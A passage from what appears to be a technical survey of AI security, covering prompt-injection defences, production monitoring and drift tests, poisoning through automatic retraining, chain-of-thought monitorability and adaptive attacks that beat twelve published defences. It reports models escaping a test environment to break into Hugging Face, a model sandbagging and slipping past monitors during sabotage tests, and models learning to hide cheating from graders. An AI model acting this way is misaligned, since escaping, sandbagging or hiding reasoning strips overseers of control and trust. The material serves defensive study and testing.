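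Some of CaMeL's losses are easy to fix. The planning model has to write a program to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs to know the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the standard tool descriptions in AgentDojo and another benchmark omit the format, and that CaMeL wasn't reasonably useful until the researchers added it. They consider adding it a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

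### Users who want a general assistant

Documentation doesn't help when the right action depends on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contains. "Send today's schedule to my boss" is data independent because the software can pass the schedule along unread, but "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" may need a different tool for each entry. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that most of the defences it surveyed can't support tasks where the choice of tools depends on the data.

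Users may object that this is what they want an assistant for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as agents and their defences both rely on current kinds of language models, so they recommend building agents for particular applications. They argue from examples, without measurements, that an email and calendar assistant loses little, since the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote.

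Tasks that let outside content choose the agent's actions are the most dangerous to leave open, although users do lose something when these tasks are restricted. In AutoDojo's tests of GPT-4o-mini without a defence, a standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user told the agent to follow outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds of task. DRIFT and Progent resist attacks on these open-ended tasks partly because they often allow only read-only tools, which must also prevent the agent from completing much of such a list.

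A developer can make different choices for different requests. The email assistant could use a fixed plan for booking meetings and run open-ended requests in a separate session that can't read private mail or send email. The assistant would handle a to-do list on a web page less well than an unrestricted agent, but an attacker who took over the session would have little to steal.

### Asking the user to confirm

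Another way to keep an agent general is to let it propose anything and have the user approve each consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a careful user of an email assistant could prevent many attacks this way. Reviewing a draft is easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant. A programmer who has to approve every command loses much of the benefit of automation, and other users may not understand the commands.

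Repeated approval requests also make people careless. Beurer-Kellner et al. and Costa et al. both warn that tired users will approve unsafe actions, though neither group measured how often this happens in their own systems. Even an attentive user can't see a secret encoded in invisible characters.

The scope of the user's approval also matters. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply, but the monitor records only that the assistant may send one message. An injected call uses the approval to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the user's real reply. If the approval covers only the exact content of the message, an injected call can send only the approved reply. An attacker who can time the replies may still learn whether some private data matches the approved text, but this is a much smaller leak.

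An email assistant could send a template reply to a planned recipient without asking, and request approval only when an address or free text comes from an email. Free text should need approval even when it goes to a colleague, because an attacker may be trying to get the colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert. The approval screen should show the full address and text, with invisible characters removed.

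## Monitoring that detects, falls back and repairs

The limits in the previous section keep a deceived email assistant from doing much harm, but they don't help a hospital detect that its classifier has begun to miss cases. For that, the hospital needs monitoring, which works as a loop. Software records the model's inputs and outputs, computes a statistic from them and compares it with a threshold. If the statistic crosses the threshold, a person or a program decides what has happened and responds. The team then updates the model, the data or the threshold.

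| Step | At the hospital | What must exist before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Store each image with its score, scanner, site and model version | Logs |
| Compute | Measure how far this week's images differ in brightness from the training images | Reference data |
| Compare | Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a set value | A threshold tried out on past data |
| Decide | Find out whether the scanner, the patients or the software changed | A person responsible |
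| Act | Send the affected images to a radiologist, or reinstall last month's model | A fallback and a saved earlier version |
| Update | Check scores against laboratory results, then retrain or move the threshold | A route by which delayed labels reach the team |

A team can't improvise most of these in an emergency. The delayed labels are especially easy to forget. A laboratory may take ten days to confirm pneumonia, and may store the result in a separate system under a different patient number. Unless someone links those results to the model's scores, the hospital can't tell which scores were right.

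### How teams monitor now

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people in 11 countries. Of these, 70% had run into problems in a running system, most often with the quality of a model's outputs. While 77% monitored their systems, only 47% of all respondents did so mainly automatically. Another 19% inspected systems by hand, and 9% relied on user feedback. About 40% said finding and fixing a problem took at least three days.

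About a third of the respondents described their difficulties with monitoring, and 21% of those difficulties concerned connecting monitoring tools to an existing system. Naveed and colleagues suggest that the designers of many such systems hadn't planned for monitoring. This is plausible, but the survey didn't measure it.

The survey can't show how much monitoring helps, either. About three quarters of the respondents who monitored had encountered problems, compared with fewer than half of those who didn't. Monitoring may reveal problems that other teams miss, or teams may start monitoring after something goes wrong.

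Teams that monitor their systems often keep poor records of why they chose their alert rules. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, reports that engineers typically set these rules by personal judgement and explain them only in chat threads or private notes. One such rule raises an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. Once the engineer who wrote it has left, nobody knows whether it is safe to raise the threshold to fifteen percent.

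### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Because labels arrive late, many monitors start with the inputs. A drift test compares a batch of recent inputs with reference data. A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which works on one number per input, such as an image's average brightness. For any brightness v, let F_ref(v) be the share of reference images no brighter than v, and F_new(v) the same share among the new images. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

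D = max over v of |F_ref(v) − F_new(v)|

Even two samples from the same source differ a little by chance. With m reference images and n new ones, D exceeds about 1.36 × √((m + n)/(m × n)) in only 5% of such comparisons. For 2,000 reference images and 500 new ones, this threshold is 0.068. The test would raise an alarm if 40% of the reference images but 50% of the new ones were darker than some value, because D would then be at least 0.10.

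In a large system, the same formula gives a threshold too low to be useful. With 100,000 inputs in each sample, the threshold is 0.006, so a shift of one percentage point sets off an alarm even if it has no effect on the model. Leest and colleagues list excessive alerts from such tests among practitioners' main problems. A team can avoid many of these alerts by deciding in advance how large a shift would matter and ignoring anything smaller.

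One strange image won't change the statistics of a batch, but a monitor can catch it by giving each input an out-of-distribution score, which measures how unlike the training data it is. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence in its top answer, where low confidence suggests an unusual input. However, a classifier can be very confident about an input unlike any in its training data. Another score measures the distance between the list of numbers the network computes just before its final answer and the lists for the nearest training images. An X-ray of a hand, sent to the chest classifier by mistake, should be far from all the training images by this measure. The team can set the threshold for flagging an image at a distance that only 2% of ordinary held-out images exceed.

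*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) defines out-of-distribution data to include noise, unfamiliar objects and malicious inputs. Out-of-distribution scores are more useful against accidents than attacks. An attacker who knows how the monitor computes its score can search for an input that fools the classifier and keeps the score low, as Carlini and Wagner did with detectors in 2017.

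### Alarms from testing every day

A team that runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate daily on fresh data has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days (1 − 0.95^30), even if nothing changes.

Sequential tests allow for this. Suppose radiologists reread a random sample of images, and the classifier normally gets 5% of them wrong. The team wants to know if the error rate has risen to 10%. It starts with a score of 1 and, after each reread image, multiplies the score by

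- 0.10/0.05 = 2 if the classifier was wrong
- 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947 if it was right

While the error rate stays at 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the score has no upward trend. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 then limits the chance of the score reaching 100 to 1%, however long the team keeps checking. If the error rate is 10% from the start, the score reaches 100 after 200 to 250 images on average.

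This test is slow to detect a late change, because the score falls towards zero in the months before it and then has to recover. The team can fix this by never letting the score fall below 1. The test will then eventually raise a false alarm, but a high enough threshold keeps false alarms rare.

### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

Even a correct drift alarm doesn't mean that the model has become less accurate. Overall accuracy is an average over groups of patients:

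accuracy = sum over groups of (share of patients in the group × accuracy in the group)

If the share of older patients doubles but the classifier is equally accurate for old and young, the inputs drift and accuracy stays the same. A new diagnostic guideline can lower accuracy without changing the images, so no test on the inputs will detect it. A failure at one small site may barely change overall accuracy, so the monitor needs to compute accuracy for each site.

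Leest and colleagues give the example of a website whose model predicts which customers will leave. Page visits from younger users suddenly drop and set off an alert. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the engineer should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, the model needs retraining. If someone has changed a data format without telling anyone, the pipeline needs repair. The statistic is the same in each case, so the engineer needs the campaign calendar, the pipeline's error logs and news about the market to identify the cause. A later section covers ways to estimate accuracy before labels arrive.

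### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 inputs are bad, and that a detector flags 95% of the bad inputs and 2% of the good ones. The number of alarms is

0.95 × 100 + 0.02 × 99,900 = 95 + 1,998 = 2,093

Only 95 of these 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5%, are correct. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need about 174 hours to find the 95 bad inputs, and the detector would still have missed another five.

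Catching all 100 bad inputs with the same false-alarm rate would raise the share of correct alarms to only 4.8%. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.02% while still catching 95 would raise it to 83%. Few detectors can do this alone, but adding a second one can come close. If a second detector with the original rates examines the 2,093 flagged inputs, about 90 bad and 40 good ones remain flagged, so 69% of the alarms are correct. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both flag the same good inputs, the second doesn't remove any false alarms.

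OpenAI monitors its models in layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes check a model's internal activity for patterns. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and agents can examine the full transcript to decide whether a person needs to step in. In September 2026, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

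OpenAI also replayed the records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face. A replay of one known incident can't show how many false alarms the same settings would raise in an ordinary week.

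Whether 4.5% precision is good enough depends on the response. The first detector raises 21 false alarms for each correct one, so an automatic response is worthwhile only if missing a bad input does more than 21 times as much harm as responding needlessly. Having a radiologist read one more X-ray may meet that condition, but switching off the classifier at a whole site probably wouldn't. False alarms also tire reviewers, and someone who has dismissed 21 of them may well dismiss the correct one too. Respondents to the survey by Naveed and colleagues named alert fatigue among the burdens of monitoring.

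### Falling back to something simpler

Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, describe the fallbacks at Trustly, a company that processes payments from customers' bank accounts. Its main model estimates the risk of fraud using data from the customers' banks. A bank's data may be missing or corrupted, and the server that runs the model may be slow or unavailable. The system responds in three steps:

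1. If a group of inputs is missing or faulty, the system switches to a model trained without that group.
2. If a model is slow or briefly unavailable, the system may try again. It weighs the details of the payment, the chance of another failure and the extra delay. With 300 milliseconds in total and 100 per attempt, it has time for three attempts.
3. If no model responds, a small model inside the payment software makes the estimate from fewer inputs.

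A team could also train the main model to tolerate missing inputs. Polleti and colleagues prefer separate fallback models because they can measure a fallback's accuracy in advance, whereas nobody knows how much accuracy the main model will lose when a particular group fails. For large payments, they suggest running the fallback models alongside the main one, so that a second answer is ready if the main model is late. Doing this for every payment would waste computing power.

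The number of possible fallback models grows quickly with the number of input groups. With N groups, there are 2^N − 2 ways to lose some but not all of them, which is 6 for three groups and 1,022 for ten. Polleti and colleagues give the number as N!, which matches for three groups but is too high for four or more. The team can drop any model that performs no better than another that needs less data. For example, a model using only group C can replace one using B and C if it performs as well.

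The fallback models were less accurate than the main model. Polleti and colleagues compared them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects both the share of fraud a model catches and the share of its warnings that are correct. The largest gap between the main model and an ordinary fallback was about 9%. The gap for the small built-in model was 58%, but fewer than one payment in ten million depended on it. The paper doesn't compare the system with one that has no fallbacks, so these figures measure the accuracy lost by using fallbacks but not the fraud they prevented.

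Trustly's system falls back when data is missing or a server is late, which software can detect reliably. Falling back because a model is probably wrong is harder, since it depends on the error-prone detectors described above. The fallback also needs enough capacity to handle the cases it receives. The hospital's monitor might normally send radiologists an extra 100 images a week, 2% of the 5,000 total, but a faulty scanner could suddenly raise that to 1,000.

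An attacker may prefer to face the fallback model because it is weaker. Polleti and colleagues want to stop fraudsters from benefiting from outages, but a fraudster who learns that a bank's data is unavailable can attack at that moment. A fallback can make up for lower accuracy by being stricter, for example by delaying large payments until the data returns. The email assistant could fall back to drafting messages without being able to send them.

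### Retraining on bad data

A fallback gives the team time to choose a repair. Reinstalling an earlier version works if a recent update caused the problem. It doesn't help if the cause is a new scanner, because the earlier version wasn't trained on data from that scanner either. Respondents to the survey by Naveed and colleagues mostly named retraining as the repair for drift. Some systems start retraining automatically when a drift test raises an alarm.

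Automatic retraining gives attackers a way to influence the model. A drift test can't distinguish a real change in customers' behaviour from many planted examples, so the system retrains on the new data in either case.

An attacker can also avoid setting off an alarm by doing the damage gradually. Suppose a mail provider retrains its spam filter every week and rejects the new version only if its catch rate is more than half a percentage point below the previous version's. A spammer who mislabels a few more messages each week could lower the catch rate by ten points in 20 weeks, and every new version would pass. If the provider also compared each version with a fixed one from before the attack, and allowed a total loss of one point, it would reject the third week's version. The messages used for the comparison have to come from people the spammer can't influence, or his labels will corrupt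 the test too.

A model's own errors can enter the data in much the same way. In the earlier example of doctors who order laboratory tests only for flagged patients, the hospital archives the missed cases as healthy. Suppose that each new model learns to miss the cases its predecessor missed, and also misses a tenth of the rest. The share of pneumonia cases caught falls from 90% to 81%, then to 73%, and reaches 59% with the fifth model. Each new model still appears to catch 90% when measured against the archive, because the cases missed earlier are not counted as pneumonia. These numbers are invented, and real models might decline more slowly, but a slower decline would not show up in the archive either.

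Having radiologists reread a random sample of the unflagged images reveals the decline. If they reread 2%, each missed case they find represents about 50 in total. The estimate is rough when there are few missed cases. With 100, there is a 13% chance that the sample will include none of them.

A team can run several checks before a model trained on new data replaces the current one. It can hold new data for a few weeks, so that complaints and laboratory results have time to arrive, and apply the provenance controls and source limits from the section on the data pipeline. It can test each candidate model on a fixed set of cases, by group as well as overall, and then run the candidate beside the current model without using the candidate's answers. Finally, a named person approves the change. These checks slow down the repair of a genuine shift, so the fallback has to be good enough to use for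 weeks. They are also weak against backdoors, because the fixed test set won't contain the trigger. If a backdoor gets through, the team will need the saved versions of its data and models.

### Training a model that monitors can read

Choices in training also affect what a team can monitor later. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or use a tool. A second model can check this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

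In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader also reads the chain of thought and lowers the score whenever the model writes that it intends to cheat, the model can raise its score either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. If it learns to cheat without writing about it, its reasoning becomes misleading and the monitor misses the cheating. OpenAI's post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* calls directly grading the chain of thought one of the clearest risks to monitorability.

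In September 2026, OpenAI recommended hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Its guidelines also call for tamper-proof records of what agents do, and for alerts that reach a person on call and automatically pause the affected training run. Graders accidentally had access to the chain of thought during some of the training of OpenAI's recent models. Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's post, including the evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability, and mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

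Monitorability can still decline. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. The overview also notes that these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors.

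In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but lower monitorability would also have reduced the number of flags if they depended on reading the model's reasoning.

The architecture may partly explain the decline. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a model passes its calculations through the same layers several times, and that part of Astra's reasoning therefore never appears as text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that the first press report had caused undue alarm, and said the company had limited its use of the technique. Another possible reason is that a more capable model may be better at controlling what it writes.

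When reasoning is missing from a model's chain of thought, whatever the cause, a developer can add monitors that watch the model's actions, or retrain it. A better filter on the text can't recover reasoning that isn't there. OpenAI therefore evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment, and says it needs auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

### A proof about guardrails

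The update step in the loop matters more if a team cannot write a complete set of rules before launch, as Vassilev (2026) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. NIST, where he works, summarises the result as showing that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

The argument, detailed in Vassilev's 2025 preprint, starts from a policy that divides prompts into acceptable and forbidden. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because prompts can be any length and a forbidden request is still forbidden with harmless text in front of it. Vassilev treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when it comes with a proof the program can verify.

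The proof adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Choose a number n and consider this statement about a forbidden prompt x:

every program that outputs x is longer than n bits

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. A program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. This program consists of some fixed code and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down, or 20 bits if n is a million, so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits. If it output a prompt, that prompt would have a program shorter than n bits, and the statement the checker had accepted would be false. A reliable checker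 therefore accepts the statement for no prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev's proof doesn't establish his conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The checker can't verify a statement about the length of programs that output a prompt, but a guardrail can block the prompt without any information about that length. For example, a guardrail that blocks every prompt is finite, and no attack gets past it. Such a guardrail is useless, so the claim has to be about guardrails that also let acceptable prompts through, but the proof never uses that condition.

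If a policy depends on what a program inside the prompt would eventually do, no checker can classify every prompt correctly. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 work on the limits of computation.

Real models limit prompt length, so a complete list of forbidden prompts could exist in principle. Vassilev's second theorem covers this case, but in one of the two situations it considers, the statement about program length is false, so a checker that rejects it is correct. His practical point is sound, since no organisation could test every text that fits into a modern model's input.

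A prompt that defeats a system may be hard to find, even if every useful system has one. Similarly, every password-protected account has a string of characters that opens it, but nobody will guess a random 20-character password. Vassilev notes that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find such a prompt, and he advises making the search require more resources than they have. Developers should keep looking for new attacks, update the guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds.

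Only testing can show whether this works. Vassilev argues that human language offers limitless ways to disguise a harmful request, which suggests that new attacks will remain easy to devise. Testers found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's 2025 classifier design but not for its latest one, which is somewhat encouraging, although the tests differed. Updates can also reintroduce old vulnerabilities, so OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

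## Testing against adversaries who adapt

The simplest way to test a defence is to run a list of known attacks against it and count how many succeed. This can catch an old fault that an update has brought back, but it overstates robustness. The listed attacks worked against earlier systems, and the defence's developers have often trained on them or tuned their rules to stop them. A real attacker whose message fails will also change it and try again, which a fixed list doesn't test.

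Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on agents running on GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model. A standard planted instruction never worked, even with no defence in place, but a program that kept rewriting the instruction succeeded in 75% of cases. The standard instruction also failed every time against all seven defences they added to this model, so the fixed test couldn't distinguish a good defence from a useless one.

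### Two rounds of broken image defences

Researchers had already learned this from work on images. After ten detectors failed in 2017, they began testing defences with programs that follow the gradient, like the search used in adversarial training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven had done well because their design made the gradient unreliable, so the attack programs missed harmful changes to the images that still existed.

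Some of these defences first cleaned the image in a step that had no usable gradient. Because cleaning barely changed the image, the attackers could calculate the gradient as if the step did nothing. Other defences altered the image at random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random versions. The attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences, and to 55% for the seventh. Adversarial training, which doesn't rely on disrupting the gradient, kept 47% accuracy on small colour photographs, and the attacks didn't contradict its developers' claims.

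By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen of these defences and got past all of them, in most cases cutting accuracy to that of an undefended model. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others had maximised a score that didn't track the attack's success, so even a perfect search would have failed. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no one can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own.

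This cycle has continued for image defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no defence that is robust in practice, offers provable guarantees and scales to large models.

### Twelve defences for language models

Research on language models largely went back to fixed lists and generic attack programs. Nasr and colleagues therefore took twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked them in four ways:

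- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose which words to change. Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable on text and used them against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks. This attacker received the part of each defence's paper that explains its method.
- Search keeps a pool of attempts. A language model reads some of them, with their scores, and writes new ones, for up to 800 queries per case.
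- People attacked agents in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the team picked the attack methods it thought most likely to work. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. The table gives the results of the search attack on agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AgentDojo tasks described earlier. The last column excludes cases where the search attack never succeeded.

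| Defence | How it works | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | Separate classifier | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
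| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | Separate classifier | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | Separate classifier | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The two prompting defences looked better on some other models, where fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to ignore planted instructions. The search raised this to 96%. StruQ, another training-based defence, failed in every case tested.

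The defences against jailbreaks did no better. RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, let through 98% of attacks from the trained attacker. Circuit breaking, which an earlier section compared with data filtering, let through all of them. The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, checks incoming text by testing whether it stops a model from repeating a secret word. The attackers got past this check and made the main model do a different task with over 80% accuracy.

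Contestants beat every challenge. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69% and the contestants, taken together, in 100%. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each combination, while the program had only one run at each and its results varied widely between runs. Three contestants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored below the program.

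The paper goes slightly too far in concluding that these defences offer almost no protection. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search program's success from 75% to 47%. In one contest task, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, however, the share rose from 1.9% to 2.4%. The defences made some attacks harder, but an attacker who could keep trying usually succeeded.

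All twelve defences rely on a model to resist or recognise an attack. Nasr and colleagues left out agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text, because most of the planted instructions in their test couldn't have changed such a plan. Their results therefore aren't evidence against the isolation designs described earlier.

The 2025 attacks also weaken the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A language model given a paper on a defence can do some of the adapting, although people still had to design the scores that guided it.

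### A procedure for the email assistant

A team could test its email assistant in seven steps:

1. Fix the version. Nobody changes the model, prompts, filters or sending rules until the test ends. If the team patches a hole halfway through, the earlier results no longer apply.
2. Tell the testers how it works. The search program beat MELON 76% of the time on a Llama model without knowing its design, and 95% of the time when it did know.
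3. Attack the whole system. Success means that private text reaches an unapproved address, not that the model writes something odd. Some tasks should let what the assistant reads affect what it does next, or a fixed plan will pass without a real test.
4. Raise the budget until success stops rising, and plot success against budget.
5. Check a sample of the graders' decisions by hand, including the failed attacks.
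6. Hold back some families of attack, so that the people who build the defence never see them before the final test.
7. Report how much legitimate mail the defence blocks and how many ordinary tasks the assistant completes at the same settings.

PIGuard shows why the last step matters. It resisted the search better than any other defense in the table, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their small gains if developers tuned them to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

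Testers can be well informed without knowing the model's weights. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows a defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not its weights. This is a sensible assumption for a commercial product because its general design usually becomes known. However, the attacker can query the defended agent for at most ten rounds, and the search program in the table typically needed more queries than that. Teams therefore need to base the query budget for their tests on their own threat model.

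Researchers sometimes lack the time or money to adapt an attack to a defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) handles this well by identifying the one defence its researchers couldn't attack adaptively within their budget, so readers can treat it as untested rather than strong.

Defences that keep learning make the first step harder. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that two adaptive jailbreak methods defeated both fixed defences it tested, and proposes one that learns from the attacks it receives. A team can't freeze such a defence without disabling the learning it wants to test. Instead, the team can save a starting version, run each attack campaign from that version with learning switched on, and include attackers who try to corrupt what the defence learns, as in data poisoning.

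### Reading the budget curve

For an attacker allowed b attempts against each target, the curve shows

success(b) = targets broken within b attempts / all targets attacked

Testing at a single attack budget can rank two defences in the wrong order. Suppose attackers who can send ten messages break version A of the assistant in 2% of campaigns and version B in 5%. With a hundred messages, they break A in 60% and B in 8%. If the threat model allows a hundred messages, B is the better choice, but a test that stopped at ten would have favoured A.

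A curve that levels off doesn't always mean that the defence has stopped the remaining attacks. The search in Nasr and colleagues' tests usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and they suspect that several parallel runs would have broken more cases. Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack, rather than the defence, has reached its limit:

- Success doesn't rise when the attacker may make larger changes.
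- An attacker with no limit on changes still fails sometimes.
- Random guessing finds successful changes that the attack program missed.
- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- An attacker without access to the model's internals does better than one who has it.

A team can easily check for the second sign. If testers may replace a pneumonia X-ray with any image, they should be able to make the hospital classifier output "healthy" every time. For the email assistant, the team can let a tester write the user's request and approve an outside address. If the assistant still doesn't send out private text, something is wrong with the test, such as a broken mail connection.

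### Graders that miss successful attacks

A large test produces more answers than people can read, so developers use language models to grade them. An attacker trained against an automatic score may learn to raise the score without succeeding. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker got high scores by repeating a string many times. They therefore checked their successful attacks by hand, and in the contest, human judges settled appeals when the automatic check had failed.

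Graders can also miss real successes, which makes a defence look better than it is. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared its automatic graders with human labels on 600 attempted jailbreaks. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The human labels contained mistakes too. Reviewers reread the 84 answers on which people and graders had disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and overturned the human label in 18.

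These error rates matter because Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal only if the graders pass it on at least 75% of requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. If the misses are spread evenly, a jailbreak that truly works on 75% of requests would get a score of about

0.75 × 0.764 + 0.25 × 0.023 = 0.58

and miss the cut. To pass, it would have to work on about 98% of requests. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks, and argue that the errors don't change how the models compare. But they measured the miss rate on only two models. The 200 answers they checked from two more robust models contained no successful jailbreaks, so nobody knows how many successes the graders would miss there.

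### What a clean result shows

Even with perfect graders, a test without a single success leaves room for some. As in the earlier formula for repeated attempts, n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest success rate p that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If none of a team's 300 attack attempts succeeds, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%. If one succeeds, the team needs about 475 attempts in total to make the same claim.

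The email assistant's requirement was that at most 1% of 100-message campaigns succeed. Because the unit is the campaign, the team needs 300 campaigns in which no attack succeeds, or up to 30,000 messages. Sending 300 messages in three campaigns wouldn't be enough, because messages within a campaign build on each other. Repeating one wording against 300 copies of the same inbox wouldn't be enough either, since the attempts may all succeed or fail together.

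The bound also applies only to the kind of attack tried. The fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini failed in all 80 cases in that part of the study, which puts its success rate below about 4%, yet the search program succeeded in 75%. More repetitions of the fixed attack would have tightened the bound without revealing the weakness. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. An experiment can't show that no attack will work, and an adaptive test is only as convincing as the effort that went into it.

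### Attacks that the defence has never met

Testing a defence against types of attack left out of its training gives some idea of how it will cope with a new one. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test of this kind for image classifiers, ImageNet-UA, with six attacks that developers aren't supposed to train on. One bends the image, and others add patterns resembling fog or snow, which a search program places where they do the most harm.

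Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the test compares each model with models trained against the attack in question. For attack A at six strengths, the score is

100 × (sum of the model's accuracies under A) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against A)

A score of 100 means the model does as well against A as if its developers had known about A in advance. The final score is the average over the six attacks.

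Kang and colleagues trained 48 models and found that training against one attack only partly protected against others. An ordinary model scored 14.0 on the held-back attacks. Adversarial training with small changes to every pixel raised this to 42.3 when the limit was 4 brightness levels. Raising the limit to 32 levels improved the score against the attack used in training from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered the score on the held-back attacks to 31.8 and accuracy on unaltered images from 83.9% to 70.8%. A developer who tested only against the attack used in training would have chosen the 32-level model, despite its worse results on the other two measures. The best model in this comparison, trained with a limit on Euclidean distance, scored 50.7 on the held-back attacks.

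The experiment is old and used a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but language model defences failed in the same way in 2025. StruQ, MetaSecAlign and circuit breaking were all trained on stored examples of attacks, and new attacks got past them. Timm and colleagues rewrite published jailbreaks to add some novelty to their test, because companies often patch the exact wording of a well-known jailbreak and leave the underlying weakness. A rewritten attack still belongs to a known family, so it is a weaker test than an attack from a new one.

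For the hospital classifier, the team could train on changes in brightness and noise, and hold back cropping and warping for testing. Once the team adjusts the classifier in response to the test results, cropping and warping have become part of its training, so the next fair test needs a different family of transformations.

### What it costs to break a defence

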